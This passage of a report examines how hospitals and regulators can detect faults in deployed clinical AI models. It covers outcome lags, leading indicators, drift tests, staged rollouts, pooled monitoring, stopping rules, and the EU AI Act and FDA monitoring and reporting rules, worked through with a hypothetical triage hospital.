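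Published reports on medical devices have these problems and others. The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a public database called MAUDE. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, manufacturers must report, but reporting is voluntary for doctors, patients and carers. The paper's search of several regulators' databases required screening records by hand, because the naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* had to find its reports by searching for manufacturer and device names.

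The reports that do exist are often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 MAUDE reports on AI devices and found that many lacked information in key fields, though the share varied greatly by field. The paper counted blank entries and "no information" as missing, but "not applicable" as complete, so it may understate the gaps. It treats missing fields as a separate problem from unreported harms.

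Nobody can calculate from the reports alone what share of harms gets reported, so the one in ten used here is an assumption. The share may well be lower for AI than for other devices. A surgeon notices when a catheter breaks, but a doctor who sees a patient too late because of a bad ranking may never suspect the software.

To estimate the recorded share, the hospital can take a random sample of patients and search their full records for harms. In a sample of 2,500, it would expect to find about 50 serious harms at the baseline rate. If staff had reported 5 of them, the estimated share would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. The 26 recorded excess harms could then represent about 120 to 790 real ones. The hospital should repeat the search regularly, since a change in reporting can hide a fault or be mistaken for one. Better still, it can monitor outcomes that don't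 depend on anyone's decision to report, such as deaths and emergency readmissions.

### Counts without a denominator

Even complete reports give only a count of harms. To calculate a rate, the hospital also needs the exposure, which MAUDE doesn't contain. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices for treating heart rhythm problems, warns that MAUDE has substantial under-reporting and doesn't record how many procedures took place, so its figures can't show which catheter is safer. The missing procedure counts also make it impossible to interpret the jump in reports about the TruDi surgical system after it gained an AI component.

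In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. No national rule in the United States requires companies to report their driverless miles, so he is too generous in considering driverless cars the one area where the problem largely doesn't exist.

For healthcare, Santoro suggests three denominators: every output the model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to the model, and every patient encounter in which the model is active. The choice can greatly change the harm rate. If the triage model recalculates each patient's ranking 20 times during the wait, a harm rate of 2% per patient is only 0.1% per output. If an update then makes the model recalculate twice as often, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

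Counting outputs is therefore a poor choice for the triage hospital. Counting patients is easy, but it includes those whose ranking no doctor looked at. Counting the decisions that the model informed is closer to what the hospital wants to know. Santoro says most electronic health records don't identify these decisions, so the hospital would have to log the ranking, the model version and the doctor's response for every patient, including those who come to no harm. Even with a rate of harm per AI-assisted decision, as Santoro points out, the hospital would need a comparison with unassisted care to show that the AI caused the harm.

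## Detecting sooner and exposing fewer people

By the time the test raises an alarm, the 1.25 fault has harmed 88 extra people at the triage hospital: 26 while the test collects cases and 62 while their outcomes are pending. The hospital can lower the total by using information that arrives before the outcomes, or by letting the model triage fewer patients until the outcomes arrive. Early information can save far more people, but only if it is linked to harm in the way the hospital assumes. Letting the model triage fewer patients doesn't depend on that link, but it slows detection.

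### Leading indicators and near misses

A *leading indicator*, such as the rate of near misses, is a measurement available before the outcome and thought to change with it. Suppose nurses at the hospital normally move 5% of patients up the queue because the model has ranked them too low, and the fault raises this to 7%. A test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate then needs about 820 decisions. The hospital makes that many in six days, and because nurses correct the queue on the day the patient arrives, there is no 90-day wait. About 4 extra people are harmed instead of 88.

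The saving depends on nurses continuing to notice badly ranked patients. On a crowded winter night they may miss some, so recorded near misses fall while harms rise. They may also learn to trust the model and stop checking it. A training course could make them more alert, raising the count even though the model hasn't changed and patients are safer. The hospital can look for such changes by comparing the near-miss count with the outcomes when they arrive, which is one reason to keep counting outcomes.

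A model's own uncertainty can also serve as an indicator. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, work out how it must relate to errors for an alarm to be trustworthy. They study models that keep adjusting themselves to new data without being told the right answers. Before release, the developer uses cases with known answers to count false warnings, in which the model is uncertain but right. After release, nobody knows the answers, but one can still calculate

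minimum error rate ≈ share of uncertain cases now − share of false warnings before release

Suppose false warnings, where the model is uncertain but right, made up 5% of all cases before release, and the model is now uncertain about 20% of cases. At least 15% of its answers should then be wrong, provided the share of false warnings hasn't grown by more than the share of cases in which the model is confident but wrong. If the model becomes less confident about unfamiliar patients but still ranks them correctly, this condition fails and the hospital gets a false alarm. The condition holds when the model is confidently wrong, but the calculated minimum is then too low to raise an alarm. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the method will detect a fault.

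A hospital that buys a closed commercial model may not be able to see how uncertain the model is. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a system that instead trains five other models to do the same task and checks whether they agree with the main model. They tested it on nearly 3,000 scans, with a main model that looks for bleeding in the brain. The more of the five that disagree with the main model, the more reason a radiologist has to look at the scan again.

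When the main model reported a bleed, these warnings improved accuracy however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the gains. For example, suppose the main model misses 10% of bleeds and wrongly reports one in 5% of healthy patients. If 1% of patients have a bleed, 1,000 negative results include only about one missed bleed, and a warning system that flags 5% of the correct negatives produces about 50 false alarms. If 30% of patients have a bleed, 1,000 negative results include about 43 missed bleeds, and the system produces about 48 false alarms.

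Agreement is reassuring only if the other models don't make the same mistakes. Fang and colleagues found that their system tended to fail on scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds. They point out that uncertainty is only one aspect of monitoring, since flawed input data can also undermine a model. If the triage hospital gave five extra models the same blood results in the wrong units, all five might agree with the bad ranking.

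### Tests for shifts in inputs

The hospital could detect that fault by checking the blood results themselves. If the update changed glucose readings from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a typical reading would jump from about 5.5 to about 99. Readings from twenty patients would be more than enough to reveal the change. The hospital sees that many patients in three and a half hours, during which the expected number of excess harms is 0.1.

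Statisticians have many tests for subtler changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of one measurement before and after release, and maximum mean discrepancy compares many measurements at once. Dolin and colleagues warn that such tests can have little power when there are many measurements, and that the choice of test can drastically alter which changes are detected.

These tests check for *covariate shift*, in which patients' recorded characteristics change but the link between those characteristics and the outcome stays the same. Dolin and colleagues say one usually can't verify that the link is unchanged without testing it explicitly. A change in the link is called *concept drift*. For instance, a new strain of an infection might make patients with ordinary readings much sicker. Detecting concept drift requires outcomes or some other source of correct answers,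 because the inputs look the same as before.

Input tests also detect changes that harm nobody. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 25 years, a difference of about four months in average age between two years of 50,000 patients each is statistically significant. Testing 40 measurements every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would also produce two false alarms a week on average. Because input tests can't distinguish an older population from a broken model, Dolin and colleagues sensibly propose following a detected shift with a test of the model's performance, and then a search for the groups the shift affects.

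### Disagreement-based monitoring

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to make that distinction without any outcomes. Their method, *D3M*, relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. Such models tend to agree about patients like those in the data and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. D3M has three steps:

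- **Train.** The developer trains the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each patient, as well as a main one.
- **Calibrate.** The developer draws a batch of cases that played no part in training, samples many alternative sets of predictions for it, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main predictions. Repeating this with many batches gives the normal range.
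- **Deploy.** The hospital calculates the same number for a batch of new patients. If it is above, say, 90% of the calibration results, the hospital raises an alarm.

The hospital doesn't need outcomes or the original training data, which may be confidential. Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version of the method that makes yes-or-no predictions. When a shift doesn't increase disagreement, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, however many new patients are in the batch. The method will also detect a rise in the highest disagreement rate with high probability if the batch is large enough.

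More data doesn't help the test when an alternative model disagrees with the deployed model more often on new patients than on old ones, but the highest disagreement rate among all the alternatives stays the same or falls. The test's power then remains about as low as its false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues show that this failure is less likely if the deployed model was accurate to begin with.

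The guarantees concern disagreement, but a hospital cares about errors. The paper connects the two by assuming that the link between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and that disagreement has risen by at least twice the size of the shift, plus an allowance for the model's original error. The second condition can't be met. If the shift changes the make-up of the patients by 10%, the share of patients on whom two given models disagree can rise by at most 10 percentage points, but the proof requires a rise of at least 20. Only the experiments, therefore, support the claim that an alarm means more errors.

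Every shift in those experiments was known to make the model worse. The table shows how often D3M detected each shift, with a 10% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the results for Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and has to retrain models while monitoring.

| Change | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
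| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

For heart patients, the results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases, so a hospital that installed D3M once could get a detector much better or worse than average. Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse on older patients, and D3M and all the rival methods detected the drop. That is encouraging, but nearly all hospitals would notice such a large change in age anyway.

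The triage hospital sees 50 patients in about nine hours, so D3M could in principle raise an alarm the same day. But with 1,000 batches of 50 a year, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean about 100 false alarms. Limiting them to one a year would require a rate of 0.1% per batch, which would make detection less likely than in the table. D3M would also miss a fault that didn't change the inputs, such as nurses ignoring the rankings, for the same reason that Solozobov's proxies didn't detect a change in the fraud labels alone.

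### Expert re-reading

Experts can supply right answers long before the outcomes arrive. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI tools that would report normal X-rays without a human reading them, which UK law doesn't yet allow. Hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, but they couldn't if no radiologist had read the X-ray. Doctors report few problems with medical devices, so waiting for reports of harm probably wouldn't be enough either. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays the AI classified as normal.

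The number of X-rays that radiologists re-read determines how many people a fault harms. Suppose 1% of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal show something important, and a fault doubles this. By IARC's exact calculation, detecting a doubling takes nine expected errors, or 900 re-readings. If the AI clears 500 X-rays a day and radiologists re-read 10 of them, the test takes 90 days, and the fault causes 450 extra missed findings. With 100 re-readings a day, the test takes nine days and the fault causes 45. Unlike in tests that use every patient's outcome, the harm here depends on volume, because the test doesn't count errors in X-rays that nobody re-reads.

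At the triage hospital, senior nurses could re-rank 20 randomly chosen patients a day. If they normally disagree seriously with the model's ranking of 10% of patients and the fault raises this to 15%, the hospital needs about 250 re-rankings to detect it. Collecting them takes 13 days, by which time there have been about 9 excess harms. This method needs fewer cases than counting harms because bad rankings, most of which hurt nobody, are more common than serious harms.

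A targeted sample finds more errors for the same work. Suppose several models disagree about 10% of patients, and nurses find a bad ranking in 28% of those cases and 8% of the rest. Nurses who re-rank only the disputed patients will find errors 3.5 times as fast as they would among the rest, but they will miss a fault that makes the model confidently wrong. The hospital can instead have nurses check patients from both groups and weight each group's error rate by its share of patients. The overall rate in this example is 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10%.

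Re-reading is useful only if what experts call an error is also what harms patients. Nash and colleagues note that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, so a new reader with stricter habits could make the AI appear faulty. Experts who see the model's answer first may accept it. If a record contains the wrong units, a nurse who relies on it will be misled just as the model was, so at least some re-rankings should start from the patient or the original laboratory report.

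### Prediction-powered inference

Expert time is expensive, but a second model can score thousands of cases cheaply. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two by using the experts' answers to correct the second model's bias. In its simplest form,

estimated error rate = machine's rate on many unchecked cases + (experts' rate − machine's rate) on the checked cases

Suppose a second model marks 12% of 2,000 rankings as wrong. Nurses check another 100 rankings and find 15 wrong, but the model marks only 11 of those 100 as wrong. The model therefore underestimates the error rate by about 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 16%.

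The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, as long as the checked cases are a random sample of the same patients. A bad second model only makes the estimate less precise, and the hospital can prevent that by giving the model's scores less weight. With the best weight and many unchecked cases, the variance is about 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the expert checks alone, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' and the second model's scores. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of checks needed. The triage hospital would need about 130 re-rankings instead of 250, and 4 or 5 people would be harmed in the meantime instead of 9. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of checks by only 9%.

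Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn this into a sequential test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The test raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate since release exceeds the highest plausible rate before release by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the hospital checks the results or how good the second model is. The second model can even be the deployed model itself.

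Their experiments used one checked case and 15 unchecked ones at each time step. In an image-recognition task with gradually worsening picture quality, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the checked cases raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' method, which uses no checked cases after release, raised no alarm in the period studied. In a question-answering task, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test using only checked cases raised one at about step 530. Compared with that test, the combined method cut the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Alarms came earlier with a stronger second model. With the weight adjusted automatically, the average alarm in the question-answering task came at step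 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest.

These reductions are modest, and in most experiments Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is higher than a hospital would want. The test also tracks the average error since release, so, like MaxSPRT, it will be slow to detect a fault that begins after a year of good performance.

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of checks but not the wait for each one. If a hospital can check a decision only against the patient's outcome at 90 days, it still has to wait 90 days. The method is most useful where an expert can judge a case immediately.

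### Staged rollout

In a *staged rollout*, the hospital first uses the model for a small share of patients and increases the share as evidence accumulates. With 10% of patients, the model makes about 14 decisions a day, so the test needs 382 days to collect its 5,230 decisions. The alarm comes on day 472 instead of day 128, but by then the fault has harmed about 32 extra people instead of 88. The statistical toll is still 26. The entire reduction comes from the outcome lag, during which the model triages a tenth as many people and the fault harms 6 of them instead of 62.

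| Relative rate | Alarm, all patients | Excess harms | Alarm, 10% of patients | Excess harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Day 318 | 87 | Day 2,375 | 65 |
| 1.25 | Day 128 | 88 | Day 472 | 32 |
| 1.5 | Day 100 | 137 | Day 192 | 26 |
| 2 | Day 93 | 254 | Day 118 | 32 |

A staged rollout is most worthwhile for large faults. If a fault doubles the harm rate, starting with 10% of patients prevents 222 excess harms and delays the alarm by less than a month. For the smallest fault, it prevents 22 and delays the alarm by more than five years. A sensible schedule would therefore keep the share at 10% for about four months, to rule out large faults, and then increase it without waiting to rule out every small one.

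Waiting longer also harms patients if the model works. Suppose, as before, that triage without the model harms 2.2% of patients. Keeping a working model from 90% of patients for 472 days then causes about 116 harms. By the time of the alarm, a faulty model causes 53 more harms than ordinary triage under a full release and 19 more under the restricted one, so the restriction prevents about 33. For a hospital concerned only with this fault, limiting the model to 10% of patients for that long would reduce expected harm only if the hospital thought the model was at least 78% likely to be faulty.

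A stage must also last longer than the outcome lag to provide any outcomes. Apple's App Store offers developers a seven-day phased release, which may be long enough to catch an app that crashes. On that schedule, the hospital would be using the triage model for every patient 83 days before it learned the first patient's outcome.

A staged rollout catches only faults that are present when the rollout begins. If the hospital updates its records software a year after the model's full release, any fault the update causes reaches all patients at once. To limit the damage, the hospital would have to stage the records update too, for example by installing it in one department first.

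### A rollout with a budget for harm

Most companies choose the size of each stage by rules of thumb. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give an algorithm that calculates it. The user sets a budget, which is the most total damage the release may do compared with not releasing, and a tolerance, which is the acceptable probability of exceeding the budget. Before each stage, the algorithm does the following:

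1. It estimates the effect of the release from the results so far, along with the uncertainty, and works out how much of the budget is left.
2. It gives the stage part of the overall tolerance. With ten equal stages and a 5% tolerance, each stage gets about 0.51%, because 0.9949¹⁰ is 0.95.
3. It finds the largest group for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within the stage's tolerance. For 0.51%, the predicted total damage plus 2.57 standard deviations must fit within the budget.
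4. It releases to that many people, up to half of those available. If no group is small enough, it releases to nobody.

Suppose the triage hospital sets a budget of 20 extra harms. It expects the model to leave the harm rate unchanged, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The algorithm's formula then gives a first stage of about 960 patients. With a budget of 40, the first stage could include about 2,430. If the first results are good, the predicted harm and the uncertainty both shrink, and the next stage can be larger.

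Li and colleagues simulated a ten-stage release 5,000 times, with 500 people in each stage, and varied their assumptions about the outcomes. With a 5% tolerance, the release exceeded its budget only about 1.2% of the time when the effect was constant, even if the outcomes were far from normally distributed. They also tried the algorithm on data simulated from summary figures for a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. With part of the budget reserved for later stages, it produced roughly the schedule LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement.

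The algorithm failed when the effect kept getting worse, because it predicts each stage from the earlier ones. The effect could easily worsen like this in a hospital if the first stages take place in a well-staffed department and later ones reach wards where nobody has time to check the rankings. The algorithm also assumes that the results of one stage are known before the next begins. With a 90-day lag, ten stages would take about two and a half years, and a hospital that didn't wait would have to count patients with unknown outcomes against the budget.

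Every release without a budget for patient harm still exposes patients to possible harm, and usually nobody has worked out how much. Some people will nonetheless object to any such budget.

### Pooling across sites

Suppose 20 hospitals like this one use the same model and all have the 1.25 fault. If each tests alone, each needs 5,230 decisions, and about 26 extra people are harmed at each hospital, or 523 in all. If they pool their data, they need 5,230 decisions between them, which they collect in less than two days, and about 26 extra people are harmed altogether.

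The outcome lag limits how much pooling can help. While the 20 hospitals wait 90 days for outcomes, the fault harms another 1,233 people whether or not the hospitals pool. Pooling therefore lowers the total harmed from about 1,756 to about 1,259.

Combining pooling with a staged rollout works much better than either alone. If all 20 hospitals use the model for 10% of their patients and pool the results, the alarm comes on day 109, after about 149 people have been harmed across all the hospitals. A good model also reaches everyone sooner, because the restricted stage lasts 109 days instead of 472. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if the model is at least 45% likely to have the fault, down from 78%.

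Pooling fails when the hospitals don't share the fault. If a records update affects only one of the 20, the pooled harm rate rises from 2% to 2.025%. The pooled test then needs about 1.9 million decisions, or nearly two years, to have good power, and by then the fault has harmed 487 people at that hospital. If that hospital ran its own test, the fault would harm only 26 people before the test had good power. The hospitals should run their own tests as well as the pooled one, and correct for the extra tests.

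Pooling results from different software versions also delays detection. If half of the hospitals have a faulty new version and half have the old one, the pooled rate is 2.25%, and the test needs about 20,200 decisions, which include 50 excess harms. If the records show which version ranked each patient, analysts can test the new version separately, and the decisions they need include only 26 excess harms.

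Clustering also limits how much information pooled data provide, because hospitals differ in how sick their patients are and in what they record as serious harm. If their true harm rates typically differ from the average by one percentage point, 20 hospitals provide no more information than about 4,000 independent patients, which is fewer than the test needs. Comparing each hospital with its own past avoids this limit, unless hospitals change their definitions of serious harm during monitoring.

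Hospitals can rarely arrange all this alone. Fang and colleagues argue that vendors must share responsibility for monitoring with individual institutions. They also think an independent body may need to oversee the monitoring, because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work.

### Stopping rules

Early detection helps patients only if somebody stops the model. If a committee that meets monthly has to approve a pause, the average wait of 15 days adds about 10 excess harms. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals could log D3M's alerts for periodic review by such a committee. Periodic review suits a noisy early signal, but it is too slow for an alarm based on outcomes.

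Before release, the hospital should therefore give a senior clinician with no stake in the purchase the authority to pause the model, and name a deputy for nights and holidays. A good default is to pause the model automatically at the agreed threshold unless that clinician gives a written reason to keep it running. The threshold should also be agreed before release, because after an alarm people can easily find reasons to argue that the baseline was wrong or that last month was unusual.

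To choose the threshold, the hospital has to know how many patients a false pause harms. At the rates assumed earlier, pausing a working model for 30 days harms about 8 extra patients. A CUSUM chart with one false alarm a year therefore leads to about 8 extra harms a year from false pauses, and one with a false alarm every ten years leads to about 0.8. But the second chart is slower to detect faults. The 1.25 fault causes 39 excess harms before the second chart detects it, compared with 21 for the first. The outcome lag adds 62 in both cases. The first chart results in fewer harms overall if such faults occur more often than about once every two and a half years.

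False pauses also cause problems that are harder to count. Staff who have twice gone back to ordinary triage because of false alarms may resist a third pause. Schirmer and colleagues point out that taking a large model offline and retraining it unnecessarily can be expensive.

Early signals need a milder response than outcome alarms because their link to harm is less certain. If there were an unusual number of near misses or a shift in the inputs, the hospital could have nurses re-rank 250 patients, which takes less than three days at 100 a day. It would pause the model only if the re-ranking also showed a problem. But an input error that anyone can confirm by looking, such as glucose readings in the wrong units, justifies an immediate pause.

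The rules should also cover when to restart the model. A paused model makes no new decisions, but outcomes keep arriving for 90 days from patients it has already triaged. In the first 30 days of a pause, the hospital learns the outcomes of about 4,110 of them. It would expect 82 serious harms if the model was working and 103 if it had the fault throughout. If the hospital restarted the model after 92 or fewer serious harms and otherwise kept it off, it would make the right decision about 85% of the time in either case, without exposing more patients to the model.

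## What regulators can rest on monitoring

If a regulator allows an AI system onto the market because its maker promises to monitor it, the regulator accepts that a fault may harm some people before any alarm. At the triage hospital, the 1.25 fault harms about 88 people before the alarm. That may be acceptable for a model that usually saves lives, but nobody can judge this without calculating the number. European law doesn't require anyone to calculate it, and American regulators are still asking for advice.

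### What European law requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to run a monitoring system that is "proportionate" to the technology and its risks. Under the European Commission's current text, providers must be able to judge from the data whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A plan to check once a year for a tripling of deaths and a plan to detect a 10% rise within a year would both count as monitoring plans, and the article sets no numerical threshold that an authority could use to reject the first.

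The provider has the duty to monitor, but the deployer usually holds the records of outcomes. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and it exempts the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement agencies. The developer of a policing tool may therefore never learn the results of the tool's mistakes.

Deployers have their own duties. They must watch the system's outputs, report relevant incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations by the European Society of Radiology, describes these duties. The six-month minimum is too short for slow outcomes. A prison that uses a tool to predict reoffending and keeps the logs for only six months will delete them about a year before the first 18-month results arrive.

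The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027, could fill some of these gaps, but it will have less force than lawmakers intended in the original Act. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the switch from some binding measures to guidance among the main changes of July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the template for monitoring plans as voluntary.

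The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring, policing and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The triage model would probably fall under Annex III, which includes emergency triage, but a model that counts as a medical device could come under Annex I.

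It is less clear whether the amendment also postponed the monitoring duties. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. The tracker Digital Policy Alert adopts this reading for some Annex I products in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. But Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, and Section 2 contains the requirements that monitoring must check, so until they apply, it is hard to see what an authority could require a provider to monitor.

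If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new dates, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. If a private hospital installs a triage model in early 2027 and does not change its design, the model may never come under Article 72, even though a change to the records software could make it dangerous.

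### When the reporting deadline starts

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

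The 15-day, 10-day and two-day limits all start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. Someone therefore has to connect a harm to the system before the time limit starts. At the triage hospital, a doctor who examines a harmed patient usually can't make that connection.

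A statistical alarm doesn't show that the fault harmed any particular patient either. Under the 1.25 fault, 2.5% of patients are harmed, and 2% would have been anyway. Even if everyone agrees that the fault is real, the chance that it caused a particular patient's harm is only 0.5/2.5, or 20%. If a fault adds harms and prevents none, this chance is (R − 1)/R, where R is the relative rate, so it reaches 50% only when the fault doubles the rate.

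The provider must report as soon as it has established a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. A company's lawyers could argue that a 20% chance that the fault harmed any given patient is too low to meet this standard. A regulator could reply that the fault has almost certainly harmed at least one of the 131 harmed patients. If the lawyers are right, the 15-day reporting period never starts when the rate of harm is raised but no single case can be attributed to the fault.

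To settle this, the Commission's final guidance on Article 73 should state that a statistical alarm about serious harm counts as awareness of an incident. The Act required the guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but FPF reports that the final version had not appeared by summer 2026.

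Even then, the deadline would affect only a small part of the harm. The 1.25 fault harms 88 people before the alarm, and about 10 more if the provider uses all 15 days and the model stays in use.

Under Article 73, makers of medical devices report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, while the EU's medical device regulation covers other incidents. As Cuocolo and colleagues explain, Article 88 of that regulation requires manufacturers to look for trends in non-serious incidents. A trend can lead to a report even if no single case proves the device was at fault, which is what the triage hospital needs. But the hospital's excess harms are serious and nobody can attribute them to the device, so neither the duty to report serious incidents nor the duty to report trends in non-serious ones may cover them.

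### What the FDA has asked

In its September 2025 request, the FDA asked a set of questions and accepted answers until 1 December 2025. In August 2026, it followed with a narrower discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't commit the agency to any approach.

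The paper suggests evaluating these devices somewhat as medical schools evaluate doctors, because nobody can test every question a user might ask. A device would first be tested on clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then have to show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions, which might not require a full clinical study.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Comments were due by 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with competing views.

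The exchange makes sense only if monitoring can catch the faults that earlier tests no longer rule out. Suppose a strict review rules out any fault that raises the triage hospital's harm rate by 10% or more, and a lighter review rules out only faults of more than 50%. Monitoring then has to catch faults from 10% to 50%. At full use, faults of 10%, 25% and 50% harm 87, 88 and 137 people, respectively, before the alarm. The FDA would have to decide whether earlier access justifies that much harm.

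A regulator would also need the means to supervise the monitoring. Section 522 of the main US law on medical devices lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale. But the agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said that the agency can't by itself oversee AI after release.

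### How much monitoring takes place

Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for AI health tools with a surveillance plan, but this does not show how many are monitored. Evidence about patient outcomes is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

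The search relied partly on links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials. A trial before or after release is also different from continuous monitoring. But a good trial would show how often patients come to harm when the device works as intended. Without one, a hospital has to estimate that baseline some other way.

Evidence about hospitals is less precise. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies relevant to AI governance in US hospitals and found that continuous surveillance was underused. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by Cuocolo and colleagues, only 29% of people who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the rules on devices and surveillance. Neither finding gives the share of hospitals that count outcomes, but that share is probably not high,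 since so few of the surveyed users considered themselves familiar with the rules.

The society's panel of 14 experts recommended that hospitals collect monitoring data as institutions instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer reports, and that providers state a device's baseline accuracy with confidence intervals. The panel also wants providers to monitor continuously and review the data every 6 to 12 months. A yearly review alone would be a poor substitute for continuous monitoring. At the triage hospital, a completed test would wait six months on average before anyone saw it, and the 1.25 fault would harm another 125 people in that time.

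### Judging the model or judging the results

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) separate two choices that regulators often treat as one: what a rule applies to and when to check compliance. A rule can apply to how a company trains its model (for example, a ban on using race as an input), to the finished model before release, or to the results after release. A regulator can set a rule about the finished model but check compliance only after something has gone wrong.

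In the example, a lender chooses between a risky model, which approves many borrowers, and a cautious one. The economy is equally likely to turn out good or bad. A quarter of the time, the training data show that it will certainly be bad. The regulator then prefers the cautious model, but the lender still earns more with the risky one. The rest of the time, the chance of a good economy is two in three, and both prefer the risky model.

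| Regime | What the lender does | Average benefit, in the regulator's view |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always uses the risky model | 2 |
| Heavy penalty for every bad result | Always uses the cautious model | 2 |
| Inspection before every release | Chooses according to the data | 2.75 minus the cost of an inspection |
| Inspection only after a bad result | Chooses according to the data | 2.75 minus a quarter of that cost |

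The heavy penalty does no better than having no rule, because it punishes lenders for bad luck. A lender that chooses the risky model when the outlook is good has made the right decision, but a third of the time the economy turns bad and the lender is penalized anyway. The lender therefore uses the cautious model even when the outlook is good, and some people who would have repaid can't get loans. A lighter penalty gives the right incentives in this example, but it could fail if the data never made a bad economy certain.

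Statistical tests add another kind of bad luck, the false alarm. Suppose one hospital in ten has the 1.25 fault, and a regulator fines every hospital whose test raises an alarm. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, 36% of the fined hospitals would have a working model. It is fairer to treat an alarm as a reason to inspect, as in the last row of the table. The inspector can then ask whether the hospital checked its inputs and responded sensibly to early signs.

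Inspection after a bad result works in the lending example because the lender expects it and makes a good choice beforehand. Nobody at the triage hospital chose to change the units of the blood results. The threat of an inspection might have made staff test the records update more carefully, but it couldn't have given them the right answer. The regulator in the lending example also sees a bad result immediately and never mistakes it for chance, so the model leaves out detection delay.

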